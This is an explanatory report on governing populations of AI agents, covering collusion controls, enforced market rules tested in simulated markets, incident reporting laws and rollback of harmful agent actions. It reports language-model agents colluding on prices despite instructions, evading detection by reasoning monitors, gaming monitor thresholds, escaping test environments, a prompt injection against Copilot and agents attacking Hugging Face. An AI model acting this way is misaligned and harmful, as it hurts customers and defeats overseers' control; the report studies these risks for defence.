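|---|---|---|---|
| Agents misunderstand each other | Structured messages | Common definitions, joint tests | Required message formats |
| Malicious instructions spread | Filters, minimal permissions | Joint security tests | Monitored channels, tracing of where data came from |
| Agents bargain deceptively | Human approval of large deals | Standards of conduct, cancellation periods | Commitment devices, reputation records |
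| Agents exhaust a shared resource | – | Usage limits | Prices, quotas, automatic slowdowns |
| Agents collude | Monitoring of messages and reasoning | Compulsory monitoring and data sharing | Detection of matching prices or bids |
| Many agents react at once and destabilise a market | – | – | Delays, automatic pauses |
| An agent makes an unauthorised deal | Human review | – | Confirmation of terms, waiting periods |
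| Private data reaches another organisation | Separate data for each counterparty, checks on outgoing messages | Maps of data flows, joint response plans | – |

Good behaviour by one organisation does least to close the gaps in the first column, as with the ten agents that overloaded a shared service. Likewise, if thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest energy supplier at once, no single agent causes the surge, but the marketplace can slow them all down.

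Collusion is different because each organisation can monitor its own agents but may profit by not doing so. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to require monitoring. They cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after they adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not built on language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

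On the open internet, without such an agreement, an organisation can restrict what its own agent may do, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. It cannot stop a failure spreading across several platforms. Reid and colleagues note that no platform operator can do so alone either, and that an operator who halted other people's agents might lack legal protection.

The framework is more useful for finding such gaps than for choosing between controls, because Reid and colleagues list measures that could work in principle without ranking them or measuring how much each reduces harm. They also leave out dealings between two consumers' personal agents, where there may be no organisation on either side to apply the controls in the first column.

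### Collusion, lock-in and dominant platforms

Mechanisms that help agents cooperate can also help them harm outsiders. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes purchasing agents that agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Each buyer might be tempted to offer a little more to secure scarce goods. A deposit forfeited for breaking the agreement would remove that temptation, as it did for the companies exchanging data. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal cartel agreements, but a smart contract would execute the terms anyway.

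Chan and colleagues warn that the losers may include people who are less able to use these technologies. Escrow companies could refuse to hold deposits for price agreements, but they would then have to examine what each agreement is for. Checking that both sides consented would not help, because the suppliers are not a party to the deal.

Popular protocols can be hard to replace even when they have serious flaws. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks. The protocol does not verify a network's claim that it offers a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally made it unavailable worldwide. A safer version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because much of the benefit comes only when others do too.

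MCP's developers now guarantee at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This makes changes easier to plan for, but it could also keep an unsafe feature in use for a year or more.

Large companies may also use agent infrastructure to keep out competitors. A platform could accept only its own agent IDs, or refuse to let an agent transfer its reputation to another platform, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp reviews to Google. A company that depends on advertising might favour a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block adverts.

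Neutral ownership of the protocols offers some protection. MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which argues that direct competitors support A2A because none of them controls it. But a platform can follow an open protocol and still decide which agents may use its service, what they pay and how many requests they can make. Chan and colleagues cite the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has pushed large platforms to work with competitors' services, but think it is not yet clear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

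## Rules, monitoring and penalties for populations of agents

A deposit restrains only the agents that agree to pay it, and sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to agree. Several researchers therefore propose rules for every agent in a market, with a monitor to detect breaches and an enforcer to penalise them. They judge safety by how the whole population behaves under the rules.

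### How Institutional AI works

Pierucci and colleagues propose Institutional AI, which penalizes harmful conduct rather than changing an agent's goals, so that even an agent that pursues only profit does better by complying.

The rules form a "governance graph", a diagram of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. An active agent might receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. A public file called the manifest records this graph, the evidence that triggers each move, the size of each penalty and how an agent can return to good standing. Agents and auditors can read the manifest, which stays fixed while the market runs.

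A rule against collusion might require every firm to choose its output independently, and change a firm's status from "active" to "warned" if the monitor finds evidence of coordination. Pierucci and colleagues consider this penalty essential because a prompt can give an agent instructions but attaches no formal consequence to disobeying them.

Enforcement has five steps.

1. A monitoring program, the Oracle, checks public records of what the agents did, such as how much each firm produced.
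2. If the evidence crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case that cites the rule.
3. A procedure in the manifest selects the response.
4. An enforcement program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows this response, applies it and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite.
5. Before its next decision, each agent receives a notice of its own status and the other agents' statuses.

The Oracle does not need access to an agent's reasoning, so the same rules can govern agents from different developers. Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time. A fined agent can regain active status through a period of good conduct, and can earn credits that reduce its fines. Without a way to regain good standing, an agent with a bad record would have little reason to reform.

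As with deposits between two agents, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must at least match the gain from a breach.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that checking rules is easier than checking agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might interact badly, whereas the rules need checking only once and the monitor tracks only a thousand statuses. This comparison is too favourable to the rules, which may need rechecking as new agents join. New agents may change how much agents can gain from a breach and how well they can hide it, and so whether the penalty outweighs the gain.

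### Instructions against enforcement in a simulated market

In a companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues tested their system in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model instructed to maximise long-run profit, sold two products. The firms could not message each other, but each saw the market's recent history and kept notes between rounds.

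The experiment replicates one by Lin, Ojha and colleagues, in which two firms could each make the same two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, and the product that cost one firm $40 cost its rival $50. The firms can collude by each not making the product that costs it $50. Under the earlier experiment's settings, where a product's price is $100 minus half its total output, the results would be as follows.

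| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 46.7 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of its dearer product | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70.00 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Once the firms had divided the market, either could earn another $200 in a round by selling 20 units of the product it had given up. But its rival could then do the same, and that prospect can keep the market divided without an explicit agreement.

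Pierucci and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no governance. In the second, each prompt contained a written "constitution" that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions. In the third, the Oracle looked for firms that changed output together, kept unusually similar outputs, dominated a product or concentrated on one product. A firm received a warning for its first breach and fines for later ones, which rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms that persistently coordinated could be suspended.

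At the lowest rate, a firm that divided the market would pay a $630 fine for an extra profit of $356. Removing the incentive would require imposing that fine in about 56% of rounds, or a 100% fine in about 20%.

Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing two measures with their competitive levels: how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm concentrated on a single product.

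| | No governance | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Written principles made little difference overall, though their effect varied by model. They lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings.

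The rules and the threat of penalties were not enough to make the agents comply. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also finds that instructions are a weak safeguard. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1 agents that set prices tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to. But neither study compares enforcement with better training. Pierucci and colleagues' firms were told to maximise profit and given a page of prohibitions, and a model trained to obey competition law might have behaved differently.

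The collusion score also fails to detect higher prices when the firms' market shares and product mix stay the same. If both firms cut their output of each product by 18% from the competitive level, prices would rise to $70, as high as in the divided market, and each firm's profit would rise to $1,582, but the score would be 0. Profits were lower under enforced rules partly because of the fines, so they do not show whether customers paid less. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds while defeating their purpose.

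### Whether agents respond to the cost or the text

The experiment cannot show whether the fines or the notices changed the agents' behaviour. Agents under enforced rules lost profit, but they also received notices with their status, the current fine rate, their number of clean rounds and advice to diversify across products. Agents with written principles saw the same fixed text in every round. A clearer test would send some agents the notices without fining them, and fine others without explaining why.

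*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides better evidence that cost matters. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices over 300 rounds. One version of their prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, while another included a note that a lower price can increase sales. Without intervention, 76% of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the second.

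Garra then tried three remedies. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced overpricing but did not eliminate it. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level and removed the clear difference between the prompts. Adding a third seller that set prices at random worked best and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark.

The damages followed an economic model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not. A cartel that expects the same fine whatever it charges has no reason to charge less. This suggests linking penalties to harm, although an enforcer would then have to estimate the competitive price.

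Penalties can also reduce cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studies a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and can then penalise one another. Among people, the option to punish raises final contributions by roughly twelve tokens. Language models of every size tested showed no such gain, and those that contributed more attracted more punishment, so the penalties often fell on the wrong players. The researchers varied the penalty's name, using words such as "fee", "points" and "punishment", but kept its cost the same. They attribute the fall in cooperation to the cost rather than the word.

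Models also differ in how they punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents donated resources to each other and could spend their own resources to punish others. Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better than when they could not punish, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. These results favour a central enforcer with fixed rules over letting agents penalise each other.

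Central enforcement also avoids a free-rider problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents can join a group that allows penalties, but they must pay to impose them. Each member gains if the others pay, so everyone may leave enforcement to someone else. Institutional AI assigns enforcement to the Controller, and the market operator has to pay for it.

How an agent responds to a fine depends partly on its instructions. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible, and Pierucci and colleagues told theirs to maximise profit. A fine matters to such agents because their instructions make money the goal. An agent told to win customers regardless of cost might ignore the fine, although the company paying it probably would not.

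### Controlled markets and entry requirements

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply similar ideas to much larger populations of agents. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many specialised agents working together. Tests of individual agents could miss it because no single agent would have all the necessary abilities.

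The paper proposes four layers of protection: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Any one measure is expected to fail sometimes, so the scheme works only if the layers tend not to fail for the same reasons. Many of the measures still need development, and the paper does not test them.

The market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would obtain outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check actions with effects beyond the market. To enter, an agent would need a permanent ID linked to its legal owner, as would any agents it helped create. The agent would also have to resist manipulation, stop when an authorised overseer told it to, and run in its own sandbox. Before accepting a high-stakes task, it would have to put up money, which it would lose if an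 independent overseer found malice or negligence.

Inside the market, agents would pay for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The database could charge a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information.

Circuit breakers would limit sudden failures. If transactions between agents rose unusually fast, the system could first raise their costs or limit agents' requests. If that did not work, it could pause all non-essential activity until overseers understood the cause. These responses would need to be fast. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in stock prices.

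The two proposals differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues publish the rules and penalties so that agents can predict the consequences of their actions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact triggers and change them over time, because agents might otherwise stay just below each threshold. A market could publish its prohibitions and penalties but hide some of the tests it uses to find breaches, as financial auditors do. It would then need a trusted outsider to confirm that the hidden tests were fair.

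*Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents trade with each other, and calls it permeable if events inside can affect the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable one to develop by accident. To contain a crisis, they suggest giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. Each user could also receive an equal budget so that wealthier users' agents could not outbid others for shared resources such as computing time, though a more capable agent might still bid more skilfully.

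Companies that join a market with these controls would have to give up some of its usefulness. Agents create value by affecting the world outside the market, so a completely sealed market would be useless, but each connection to the outside can also let harm out. No single company can decide how permeable the whole economy is, so one that accepts the limits alone may lose business without making the economy much safer.

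### How institutions affect what groups can do

Rules can also help agents achieve more together. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites the example of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. By working together, they gained abilities that they probably lacked alone and used them for purposes nobody had authorised. Törnberg therefore distinguishes a group's capability from its alignment with human purposes, and warns that a rule may improve one while harming the other.

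Agents can write scientific papers much faster than reviewers can check them. To get more reviewers, a journal could require an agent's operator to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting its own. But operators might produce superficial reviews or trade favourable ones, so the journal would also have to check the reviews. It should choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, to reduce shared errors.

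Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions. They require agents to contribute to shared resources and keep agents' judgements independent. They also call for authority that people can challenge, separation of functions, ways to correct errors, human control over goals, and regular revision of the rules. He presents them as hypotheses. It is not yet known how agents will respond to such rules, what informal practices they will develop, or how several rules will work together.

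Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. This is hard to do with human institutions, whose members and histories also differ. MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that he designed and runs, applies five of the principles and records its decisions publicly. It is an example of how to conduct such research, but it does not yet show that the principles work.

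### Penalties for agents that can copy or restart

Human institutions rely on people keeping the same identity and caring about their reputation. Törnberg notes that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, which weakens both. In the Cournot experiment, neither firm could leave the market and return under another name.

The first breach brings only a warning, so a firm that could re-register after every warning might never pay a fine. In the experiment, the first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average. At $356 a round, five rounds of market division would bring in almost $1,800 of extra profit, so re-registering would have to cost more than that to be unprofitable. A fee that high would also discourage honest newcomers, though the market could refund it after a period of good conduct.

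Fines that the market deducts automatically are harder to escape than suspensions or bad reputations, because the money is gone before the agent can restart. Penalties that depend on an agent's record must stay with its operator, as Törnberg also argues. The operator can then change the agent's instructions or replace it with a better one.

A penalty may not change the agent itself. The firms in the experiment kept notes and received their status every round, but a fresh copy would have no record of an earlier fine unless someone supplied it. Other copies with the same defect would also behave as before. Pierucci and colleagues suggest using records from well-governed markets to train future models. Training could make the change in behavior last, but it might also teach agents to satisfy the monitor.

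If a market suspends all of an operator's agents because one is faulty, customers whose agents did nothing wrong lose their service. If it suspends only the faulty agent, the operator can replace it with a copy. A reasonable compromise would be to stop that agent, fine the operator, and suspend its other agents only if they share the defect or the breaches continue.

### Oversight of the enforcer

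An enforcer can make mistakes or abuse its position. In Institutional AI, the Controller may apply only the penalties in the manifest, and its log lets auditors reconstruct every decision. In the experiment, the system blocked 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. These safeguards can show that the enforcer followed its rules, but not that the rules were fair. Firms in the experiment could regain their standing through good conduct but could not appeal a mistaken fine.

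Törnberg would require enforcers to record their reasons and let independent reviewers overturn their decisions. He warns that appeals can repeat the original bias if the reviewers are not truly independent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take over a central enforcer and turn it against others. They want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate and intervene, but dividing power may slow the response to an emergency.

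AI overseers may be needed to keep up with the volume of transactions, but they can be fooled too. The experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* steered agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition without another language model being able to detect it from their written reasoning. An overseer should therefore examine what agents do as well as how they explain it. The paper also proposes that agents pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect real markets.

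### From simulated markets to open networks

Simulations leave out many features of real markets, such as uncertain demand, reputations and existing regulation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* counters that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, including stable competitors and predictable seasons. Those features are a good reason to take collusion between agents seriously, but they do not show that penalties that work in a simulation will work elsewhere.

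The Cournot enforcer had unusual advantages. It could see both firms' output and take money directly from their profits, and the firms had no private way to communicate. A marketplace that handles all its sellers' orders and payments comes close to this position. Nobody is in that position on the open internet, where agents can use private channels or move to a service with weaker rules. Pierucci and colleagues want to test their system with three or more firms and with direct communication between them.

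New sellers can enter an open market, an advantage that the Cournot experiment left out. A newcomer was the most effective remedy in Garra's experiment, and it worked without anyone having to prove collusion or collect a fine. But that newcomer set its prices at random, so it could not learn to collude. A real newcomer might find it more profitable to match the existing sellers' high prices than to undercut them.

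## Detecting, containing and undoing harm

Penalties and market rules will not prevent every harmful action. When one happens, someone has to notice it, stop the harm from spreading and repair the damage, often with help from companies that did nothing wrong.

Suppose a bakery tells its purchasing agent to order 40 bags of flour at £15 each. The wholesaler has just changed its catalogue so that one unit is a pack of ten bags. The agent misses the change and orders 40 units, or 400 bags. The wholesaler's shipping agent sends them, and a payment company's billing agent charges the bakery £6,000 instead of £600.

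### Reports from people and agents

An incident report describes an event that caused harm or could have done so. Chan and colleagues think a reporting system for agents needs ways to file reports, filter out worthless ones, and analyse and respond to the rest in large numbers. They would let agents file reports too, because agents that deal with many others may see harm that developers can't. The shipping agent, for example, could notice that the bakery has never bought more than 50 bags and alert both companies before the lorry leaves. Agents would need training to report incidents and a channel for doing so. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is known to have alerted a person.

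A report is more useful if it helps explain the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to investigate accidents. It distinguishes system factors, such as an agent's training and the software around its model, from contextual factors, such as its task, tools and information. It calls visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act "cognitive errors". In the flour order, the missing check on unusual quantities is a system factor, the new catalogue is a contextual factor, and overlooking the pack size is a cognitive error. The wholesaler could fix the catalogue, but whoever built the bakery's agent would have to fix the other two problems.

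Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in every report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant extracts, with private details removed | All inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, settings and public documentation | Training details, a log of changes, and a way to run the same version again |
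| Tools | What each tool was and what it let the agent do | Each use of the tool, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Public information about AI incidents often leaves their cause unclear. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They suggest keeping logs for longer when agents handle money or do other risky tasks, even if nobody has reported a problem.

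Agents can write convincing false reports in large numbers, which could overwhelm the people who read them. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are genuine, and its filter passes 90% of genuine reports and 5% of false ones. Staff then read 585 reports, and about 15% are genuine. If an attacker adds 100,000 false reports, staff must read 5,585, and fewer than 2% are genuine.

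Chan and colleagues suggest linking reports to a legal identity, which would let the regulator limit how many each person can file. The regulator could also prioritize reports that cite a transaction in the other party's records. It should be careful about counting agreement between agents as confirmation, because ten copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. Whistleblowers would need a separate, anonymous route.

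Reports from counterparties matter most when an agent runs on a private machine, because no vendor has logs of its model calls and its operator may be the person causing the harm. The people and agents it deals with may then be the only witnesses willing to report it. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such agents urgently require independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

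A counterparty can record the agent's messages, the account it used and where it asked for money to go. That may be enough to warn others or freeze a payment. But if the agent was anonymous, a report of these details may not help anyone find its operator. Chan and colleagues also leave open which organisation should respond.

### Deployment cards and independent investigations

Individual reports of a problem do not show how common it is. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", regular reports on how their models behave in use. Existing model cards rely mainly on pre-release tests, which can miss rare behaviour.

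A deployment card would cover both customers' use of a model and the company's own. For customers, it could report misuse, cases referred to the police, attempts to bypass safeguards, and how often the model cheats or misleads users. For internal use, it could report how often agents try to escape their test environments or collude with one another, and how many employees can access the model's weights. Companies could publish a card every quarter and show some of the data only to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think that developers already have most of this information and that one company's card could pressure others to follow.

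A higher figure would not necessarily mean more escape attempts, since a company that detects 90 out of 100 would report more than a company that detects 50 out of 500. The cards would also miss many harms between agents. For example, the developer of the bakery's model would see only an agent that successfully completed an order.

METR, which later helped examine the Hugging Face attack, wants companies to log serious misbehaviour by agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would record which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace the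 behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

An investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The researchers who examined OpenAI's agents could not run the main model.

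*If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why a harmful action alone does not establish its cause. A model may have acted for a benign reason, and researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A company that assumes bad motives may therefore change the wrong part of the model's training.

Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, of which 24 came from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published. Companies shared only two anonymously. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

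METR's proposal also focuses on one developer at a time. To investigate the flour order, someone would need records from the bakery, the wholesaler and the payment company, and no single developer could grant access to all of them.

### Which laws require incident reports

Few laws required AI incident reports in late 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Several US states have since passed their own. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no US federal law clearly requires companies to disclose that their agents have broken out of a test environment.

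| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
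| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The three state laws share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. One purpose of reporting is to prompt an investigation, but a company may not know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

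The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The kinds of harm include death, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law (DLA Piper, 2025). Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did but that future incidents may not qualify. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably did not, and note that the European Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches, is not binding.

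OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

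None of these definitions has a separate category for harm that arises when different companies' agents interact. The EU's word "indirectly" could cover harm that passes through another company's agent, if it is serious enough. But the model's provider has the duty to report it, and may never learn what happened. The bakery, the wholesaler and the payment company would have no duty under any of the four laws to report the flour order. A fault that caused thousands of such orders could also go unreported if each developer saw only a few.

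Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. In October, Anthropic told the US government that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. In response, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for this, while NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

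GovAI recommends extending the legal duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data and make their agents easier to identify. Covering near misses would increase the number of reports, but it would let regulators learn from a wrong order that someone caught in time.

### Suspending agents, credentials and channels

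Containment stops a harmful event from getting worse. The operator can suspend an agent instance, which stops that copy but keeps its memory and history for investigators. A service can revoke the credentials the agent uses, or close the whole channel that agents use to reach it. These broader measures work without the operator's help but affect more innocent users.

Suppose 2,000 businesses order from the wholesaler through agents. The bakery's agent belongs to an operator that serves 150 of these businesses and uses one credential for all its agents. Each business loses £20 for every hour it cannot order automatically.

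| Measure | What it stops | Other businesses affected | Their hourly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the bakery's agent | New actions by that instance | 0 | £0 |
| Revoke the operator's credential | Orders from all the operator's agents | 149 | £2,980 |
| Close the agent channel | Orders from all agents | 1,999 | £39,980 |

Suspending one agent is enough if only that agent misread the catalogue. If each agent had its own credential, the wholesaler could block only the bakery's agent. If many agents have misread the new pack size, the wholesaler may have to close the channel until it corrects the catalogue. Each wrong order costs £700 to put right, so closing the channel for an hour is worthwhile if it prevents at least 58 wrong orders.

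A company that cannot see which agents are faulty may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. Guidance from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns of this risk and recommends making agents' behaviour observable and building controls that isolate the part causing trouble.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm too. If the wholesaler suspends its shipping agent after a customer has paid for flour but before it ships, the customer is left without the money or the flour. A suspension procedure should therefore list unfinished tasks and have a person or another agent complete or cancel each one.

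### Saved states and compensating actions

One of the two main ways to undo what an agent has done is to save a copy of a system's state before the agent acts and restore it if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues cite an early example from 2024, when Patil and colleagues built software that runs language models and can return to a previously saved state.

Restoring an old copy works well for files and databases under one company's control, but it also removes every legitimate change made since. If the wholesaler restored its order database to the moment before the bakery's mistake, it would lose the orders other customers had placed afterwards.

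In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database that a company's live service used. A backup can reverse a deletion like this only if the agent has no permission to delete the backup as well. Even then, a company that backs up its data every night could lose almost a day's records.

The other way is to take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund for a payment or a return for a delivery. This leaves other customers' orders intact, and the records still show both the mistake and its correction. Compensating actions can also work between companies, where restoring a saved state usually isn't possible because the bakery cannot restore the wholesaler's database.

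If malicious instructions spread between agents in messages, the channel's administrator can take the messages down, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But an agent that has already read them may have stored the instructions in its memory, so its operator may also have to restore an earlier copy of that memory.

### Reversing the flour order

Once the bakery's owner notices the £6,000 charge, the companies can undo the mistake in four steps.

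1. All three companies mark the order as disputed. This stops their agents from acting on it further, for example by charging a late fee or buying more flour to refill the warehouse.
2. The billing agent reverses the £5,400 overcharge. The payment company holds this money until the flour comes back, so that the wholesaler does not lose both.
3. The shipping agent arranges the return of the 360 extra bags. The wholesaler inspects them and puts the undamaged ones back in stock, and the payment company releases the money to the bakery.
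4. The wholesaler corrects the order from 400 bags to 40 and closes it.

The companies undo the steps in reverse order because each later step relies on the records of earlier ones. If the wholesaler corrected the order first, its shipping agent might reject the 360 returned bags because no order mentioned them. If the bags came back before anyone dealt with the bill, the billing agent might automatically refund the returned goods and then refund the overcharge too.

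Some of the loss remains. Suppose the extra delivery cost £200, the collection costs another £200, and 20 bags worth £300 tear on the way. The companies have to divide that £700 between them. They also cannot recover the time they spent, or a sale the wholesaler lost because its flour was at the bakery. The total loss depends on when someone notices the mistake.

| When someone notices | Steps to reverse, in order | Loss that remains |
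|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | Order | Almost none |
| After shipping, before billing | Shipping, order | £700 |
| After billing | Billing, shipping, order | £700, plus any bank charges |
| After the bakery has used the extra flour | Nobody can return the flour, so the companies must agree a price | Depends on whether the bakery could sell what it baked |

The companies need matching records to carry out these steps. The order, delivery and bill should share a reference number, and all three companies should record the same quantity in the same unit. If the bakery records "40 bags" and the wholesaler records "40 units", each can correctly say that its own records contain no mistake.

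Each reversal also needs its own number. Suppose the billing agent sends the £5,400 refund but receives no confirmation because the connection fails. If it tries again with the same number, the payment company can recognise the second request as a repeat and ignore it. Without the number, the bakery could receive £10,800.

A reversal can also fail partway. The bakery might get its refund approved but refuse to let the lorry collect the flour. The shared record should then show which steps are complete, so that a person can settle the rest without repeating or missing a step.

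Companies can agree on the conditions for reversal before they trade. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could agree that a deal between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. But sellers may resist such terms, because they cannot predict demand if buyers often undo their orders. A dishonest buyer could also order all of a wholesaler's flour to keep it from a competitor, then reverse the order a week later.

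### When easy reversal discourages supervision

Rollback creates moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that if developers and users can easily undo whatever goes wrong, developers may put less effort into oversight layers and users may monitor their agents less. Whoever runs the rollback system then bears the consequences of the weaker supervision.

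Suppose 1% of the bakery's orders are wrong, and each wrong order costs £700 to put right. The owner could check every order before it ships. Each check takes £3 worth of time and catches 90% of mistakes, so it saves an average of £6.30 (0.01 × 0.9 × £700), which is more than it costs. But if the payment company offers free rollbacks and covers the £700, the owner saves nothing by checking and has a reason to stop.

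Chan and colleagues reply that rollbacks could come with insurance terms, such as premiums or a deductible, the part of each loss that the user must pay. With a deductible of *D*, a check saves the owner 0.009*D* on average, so a check that takes £3 of effort is worthwhile once *D* exceeds about £333. A deductible of £350 would therefore restore the incentive to check and still leave half the loss covered. A fixed monthly premium would not restore it, because the owner would pay the same with or without checking, so the premium would have to rise with the number of rollbacks.

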